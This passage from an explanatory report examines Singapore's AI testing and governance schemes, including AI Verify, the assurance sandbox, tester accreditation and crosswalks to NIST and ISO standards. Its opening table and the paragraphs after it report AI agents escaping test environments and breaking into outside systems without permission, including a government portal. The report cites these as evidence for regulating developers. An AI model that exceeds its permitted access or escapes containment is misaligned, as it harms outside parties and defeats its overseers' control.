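By then the risk was no longer hypothetical. The table draws on *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026), *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026), and Lee's report of Tan's September speech.

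| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code |
| August | Meta | A model got internet access by accident and exploited a flaw in another company's systems |
| September | Anthropic | In four incidents, Claude models entered outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests |
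| 23 September | OpenAI | An agent had broken into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal in June |

AI Verify could not have prevented these break-ins, even if Singapore law had made it compulsory, because it is for companies that want to check their own applications, and several of these incidents began inside the developers' own tests. The incidents are therefore weak evidence against voluntary testing of a bank's loan model, but much better evidence for placing duties on the developers of the most powerful models, including a duty to contain their tests.

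Tan came close to describing such duties on 24 September. He told the FutureChina forum that countries need not regulate AI in the same way but should agree on when extra safeguards apply, especially once an evaluation shows that a system has crossed an important capability threshold. The safeguards could include restricting access to dangerous capabilities, limiting the tools a model can reach, and ensuring that operators can intervene. He said that evaluations show what a model can do, while guard rails determine what it is allowed to do.

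This is his clearest account of how testing and rules fit together. The test result would trigger the restriction. If tests showed that a model could break into well-defended computers unaided, for example, it would face tighter controls than one that could not. But Tan was speaking about agreement among countries. He set no threshold and did not say that Singapore would write one into law.

On 7 October he answered questions in Parliament about the Australian breach. He said that existing rules, including those on reporting incidents, apply to agents. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Elysia Tan, 2026) paraphrases him as adding that sector regulators already work with operators of critical infrastructure on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not". Alex Yam asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the local authorities, since OpenAI had found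 the breach in August and told Australia only weeks later. AsiaOne reported that Tan Kiat How said Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility and would keep reviewing its reporting rules. He did not say that developers must promptly notify the authorities. He argued that attackers can adapt public models anyway, so Singapore's organisations have to protect themselves.

He also mentioned an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, who used an AI-generated script to send out emails and exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers. Any testing scheme, voluntary or compulsory, seems unlikely to cover a script that one employee made on their own initiative. Tan recommended that organisations know which tools their staff use and set policies for them.

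Teo had said in a written answer the day before that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, as CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported, and that no government agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent. In September she had compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and said that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time. Like Tan, she treats tests as a step towards rules, and on 2 October she said that testing provides the "essential evidence" for deciding which safeguards and limits to set.

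All this applies the existing position without changing it. A change would have meant a bill, a deadline or a stated trigger. Tan's reply repeated the ministry's answer to Low from a year earlier almost word for word, including the phrase "extensions of existing challenges" and the promise to review how to strengthen the frameworks. When another member asked in August about reports of autonomous attacks by OpenAI's models, MDDI (2026) had simply referred her to Tan's reply of 5 May, which predated OpenAI's disclosure. Teo described the study of stronger safeguards as continuing, not new.

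The government has been bolder abroad. On 26 September the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a treaty that sets general obligations first and leaves the details to later agreements. There is a good reason to act internationally, because the leading developers are foreign and a small country has little power over them by itself. But that reason does not explain why a local company that uses AI to screen job applicants should remain free to skip testing.

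In Singapore, the government kept to the same order of steps. On 4 November Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, proposed a registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), Jasmin Lau, a Senior Minister of State in the same ministry as Tan, supported the aim but said the government would first work with industry and build on emerging standards, then assess whether it needed a national registry. The financial sector may again move first, as MAS is developing a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

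## How do companies and other countries take part?

Tan told European companies at the EuroCham summit in November 2025 that the AI Verify Foundation had more than 200 corporate members. He said its role was to manage the open-source code and build a community of people who test AI. In the same speech, he cited a ministry survey in which about 7 in 10 companies used AI, up from 5 in 10 a year earlier, so only a small minority of the companies that use AI can be members. Membership is also weak evidence that a company tests anything, since most of the entries in the AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* are general statements of support.

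Tan's remark that the Foundation's guidelines and testing kits help to assure hospital staff and patients is better supported. Changi General Hospital, whose colonoscopy summaries were tested in the 2025 pilot, later introduced a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. So at least one hospital uses outside testers for a tool where a wrong answer could hurt someone. It is harder to say whether this reassures patients, since the hospital kept its scores for the colonoscopy summaries confidential.

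### Who steers the Foundation

The Foundation began in June 2023 with seven premier members and more than 50 general members. The premier members were IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. According to the launch announcement Microsoft published, they set AI Verify's "strategic directions and development roadmap". The roadmap determines which tests developers build first. The announcement does not cover how the premier members resolve disagreements or whether IMDA can overrule the others.

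The seven seats represent only four American technology groups and the Singapore government. IBM owns Red Hat, IMDA is a Singapore government agency, and Temasek is owned by the Singapore government.

The AI Verify Foundation still listed the same seven premier members in December 2024. Aicadium may since have become a general member. In 2023 it called itself "a premier member" in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, but by August 2026 nearly the same statement appeared among the general members' statements, without the word "premier". The general members now include Alibaba Cloud, Bosch and several firms that sell AI testing.

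### How the sandbox works

A company that wants more than membership can bring an AI application to the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which IMDA and the Foundation opened on 7 July 2025 to continue the pilot. The sandbox introduces the company to a specialist tester. It offers no regulatory approval and no software environment to test in, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), although "sandbox" often means a scheme in which a regulator relaxes its rules for an experiment.

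The company that built or uses the application submits it for testing on much the same terms as in the pilot, though the underlying model may also handle images or sound. A testing firm then examines the application for up to three months, looking for risks such as made-up facts, leaked data or a lack of human oversight. At the end, the company and the testing firm publish a case study or report, which may leave out the scores.

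The sandbox is more of a research programme than a service because, to be accepted, each application has to add something new to what IMDA and the Foundation know about testing. A shop whose chatbot resembles one they have already covered may therefore not qualify, even if it needs the test.

By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total evidently includes the pilot. Roy Choudhury counts from February 2025, when the pilot began, in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), and the pilot's 17 applications and the latest group's 13 add up to 30. So the sandbox itself had added 13 applications in about ten months.

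Those 13 are more varied than the pilot's, and some are riskier. AIDX tested MangaChat, a chatbot that gives children and young people early emotional support. Asenion tested an AI agent that helps with hiring, and Knovel Engineering tested accounting software that uses agents. Vulcan tested whether a Thai company's staff chatbot could handle Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai typed in Roman letters. In another case, the Foundation named Vulcan as the tester but didn't name the retailer whose chatbot Vulcan tested.

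### Who counts as a qualified tester

A hospital that gets two quotes for testing a chatbot, one based on 100 prompts and the other on 10,000, has no easy way to tell which firm is competent. EDB (2026) reported that the Foundation sees this as a general problem because nobody has clearly defined what makes an AI testing firm qualified. To address this, Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026.

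A firm applying for accreditation must sell testing as a service, not only software, and state which tests it can perform. The Foundation checks that claim against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. The firm must also show a relevant track record, a commitment to do business in Singapore, sustainable finances and enough capacity to do the work. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must reapply.

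Ng Cher Pong of IMDA named the first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had experience from testing applications in the 2025 pilot, so it is not yet clear how the programme will treat a firm the Foundation does not already know.

The accreditation covers only the firm's competence at particular tests. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says that it is "not a guarantee" that a tested system is safe, and that it does not cover later updates. The published criteria contain no separate check that a tester is independent of its client, although Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion said at the Foundation's May event that accreditation would let firms prove their independence.

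### Suppliers who help to shape the tests

Google, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce all sell AI, and as premier members they got a say in which tests the Foundation develops. A supplier could benefit if the Foundation left the tests of that supplier's weaknesses until last. Chee reported that IMDA also consulted more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on the newest guidance, the Starter Kit for agents, along with government agencies and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

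Suppliers are worth asking because they know better than most how their systems fail, and there is no public evidence that any supplier has weakened a test. But such influence would be hard to spot. For example, the sandbox tests applications rather than the underlying models. This suits model suppliers, because the company using the model then does most of the explaining and repairing. But the pilot's organisers also had a sound technical reason for testing whole applications, and an outsider cannot tell from the decision alone which consideration mattered more.

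Open code partly addresses this worry. If a supplier added a fairness formula that favoured its own products, anyone could find it, and the licence lets critics publish a corrected version. But openness offers very little protection against missing tests, because reading the code won't show which tests the premier members decided not to fund. Outsiders can write those tests themselves if they have the money and expertise.

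The other reply is that independent firms do the testing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues in general that outside assurance prevents conflicts of interest and makes the process more credible. It does help in the sandbox, because a company has less room to choose flattering data when another firm designs the test. But in an ordinary commercial test, the client picks and pays the tester, who would like to be hired again. The Foundation also accredits the testers, judging them partly against guidance that suppliers helped write. So even though the testers are independent of the application's owner, they are not wholly independent of the system that the suppliers help steer.

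IMDA's ownership of the Foundation is probably a stronger check than either, because the suppliers take part at IMDA's invitation. But IMDA is also responsible for growing Singapore's digital industry. Publishing how the premier members reach their decisions would take little effort and let outsiders judge for themselves.

### How a crosswalk works

In his May 2025 ATxSummit keynote, Tan said that Singapore, as a small and connected country, wants to contribute to a global AI ecosystem that is "trusted, inclusive, and interoperable". Interoperable rules let a company reuse in one country the work it did for another. According to MDDI, Teo argued in Paris in February 2025 that countries cannot always harmonise their standards but should at least try to make them interoperable.

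Singapore mainly does this through crosswalks, tables that match the requirements of one framework to those of another. IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their first in October 2023. It covers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that groups a company's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

For example, a hospital that builds an application on another company's language model has to assess, under AI Verify's item Accountability 9.5, whether the third party's "black box" model suits its purpose and what the model's limits are. The hospital might write two pages recording that the model handled typed reports well but misread handwriting (an invented finding). In the crosswalk, NIST (2023) places item 9.5 beside GOVERN 6, the category for risks from third-party software and data. If an American partner asks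 how the hospital deals with GOVERN 6, the hospital can hand over the same two pages.

They won't be enough on their own, because several other AI Verify items are also listed beside GOVERN 6. The table paraphrases them from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex* (2024).

| AI Verify item matched to GOVERN 6 | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1.2 | Publishes a privacy policy, which can disclose the role of third parties |
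| Reproducibility 3.13 | Checks the vendor's claim about accuracy |
| Safety 4.4 and 4.5 | Assesses how the system might fail and plans a backup |
| Data governance 8.1 to 8.4 | Checks the quality, origin and lawful use of data, and the skills of staff |
| Accountability 9.5 | Assesses whether the third-party model suits the purpose |

The crosswalk covers only process checks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out that IMDA and NIST left out the technical tests because NIST has no testing toolkit to match them to. The bank in the loan example could still show an American partner its 15-point gap in wrong refusals, since NIST suggests comparing error rates between groups.

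After IMDA extended AI Verify's process checks to generative AI, the two agencies produced a second crosswalk in May 2025, this time to NIST's profile of generative AI risks. It is much more detailed than the first, matching individual recommended actions instead of broad categories (NIST, 2025). The numbering also appears to have changed, since several entries on third parties now point to Accountability 9.7.1. A company with an old AI Verify report therefore needs to check which version the report used before relying on the new crosswalk.

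### From matching documents to a common test

AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) does the same for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard's section on suppliers and customers, for example, corresponds to AI Verify's Accountability items 9.6.1 to 9.8.1. An outside auditor can certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Verify paperwork may shorten their preparation for the audit, but it doesn't replace the audit.

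Testers need a common method to make their results comparable, and none of these tables provides one. Singapore has proposed such a method to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish international standards. The proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would set out how to run benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) states that the proposal builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox. If two firms tested the same chatbot under such a method, a customer could reasonably compare their figures, which is what participants in the 2025 pilot had asked for.

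The method is still a draft. The first vote on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* (2025). A year later, ISO listed it as an approved work item with a draft from a working group, at stage 20.00, when a project enters the committee's programme. ISO has registered it as a technical specification, a type of document it uses when a subject is still developing, although Enterprise Singapore, the government agency for business development, calls it an international standard. The specification covers only systems that take in text and produce text. The hiring agent in the sandbox and the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 do more than that.

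In June 2026, Enterprise Singapore signed an AI pact with the standards bodies of South Korea, Britain, Australia and Canada (Jhoo, 2026, *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules*). They plan to write joint technical reports, run pilot projects in fields such as health care and submit their drafts to the international committee. They did not agree to accept each other's test results.

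### Does any country accept Singapore's tests?

No foreign regulator is known to have accepted an AI Verify report, or a test from the sandbox, in place of its own requirements. Under mutual recognition, Singapore and Canada, for example, would each accept tests carried out in the other country. With a crosswalk, the Canadian regulator would only learn which Singaporean document to look at, and could still order a new test.

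The Future of Privacy Forum is more hopeful, and sees the first crosswalk as a step toward using frameworks interchangeably across borders. That may work for paperwork, but the obstacles are larger for test results, because AI Verify has no pass mark, companies using the Starter Kit set their own thresholds, and a foreign regulator may never see the scores. An AI Verify report does not exempt a company that sells in the European Union from the AI Act.

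Singapore's other AI testing agreements with foreign governments are about working together. It published a joint testing report with Japan in February 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, and its AI Safety Institute signed a cooperation statement with its French counterpart that May. The closest thing to a certificate accepted across borders is a privacy certification scheme led by Singapore and the United States, which gives access to nine economies, TechNode Global reported. The scheme covers how companies handle personal data, not how their AI behaves.

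Even willing governments would have to decide what to recognise. A test showing that Fourtitude's chatbot handles Malaysian sensitivities well is of little use to a Canadian regulator. Recognising testers would be easier than recognising test results, and would let a Canadian regulator trust a Singaporean firm to run a Canadian test. The accreditation programme could become a basis for this, though it requires a business commitment in Singapore, which would be awkward for foreign firms.
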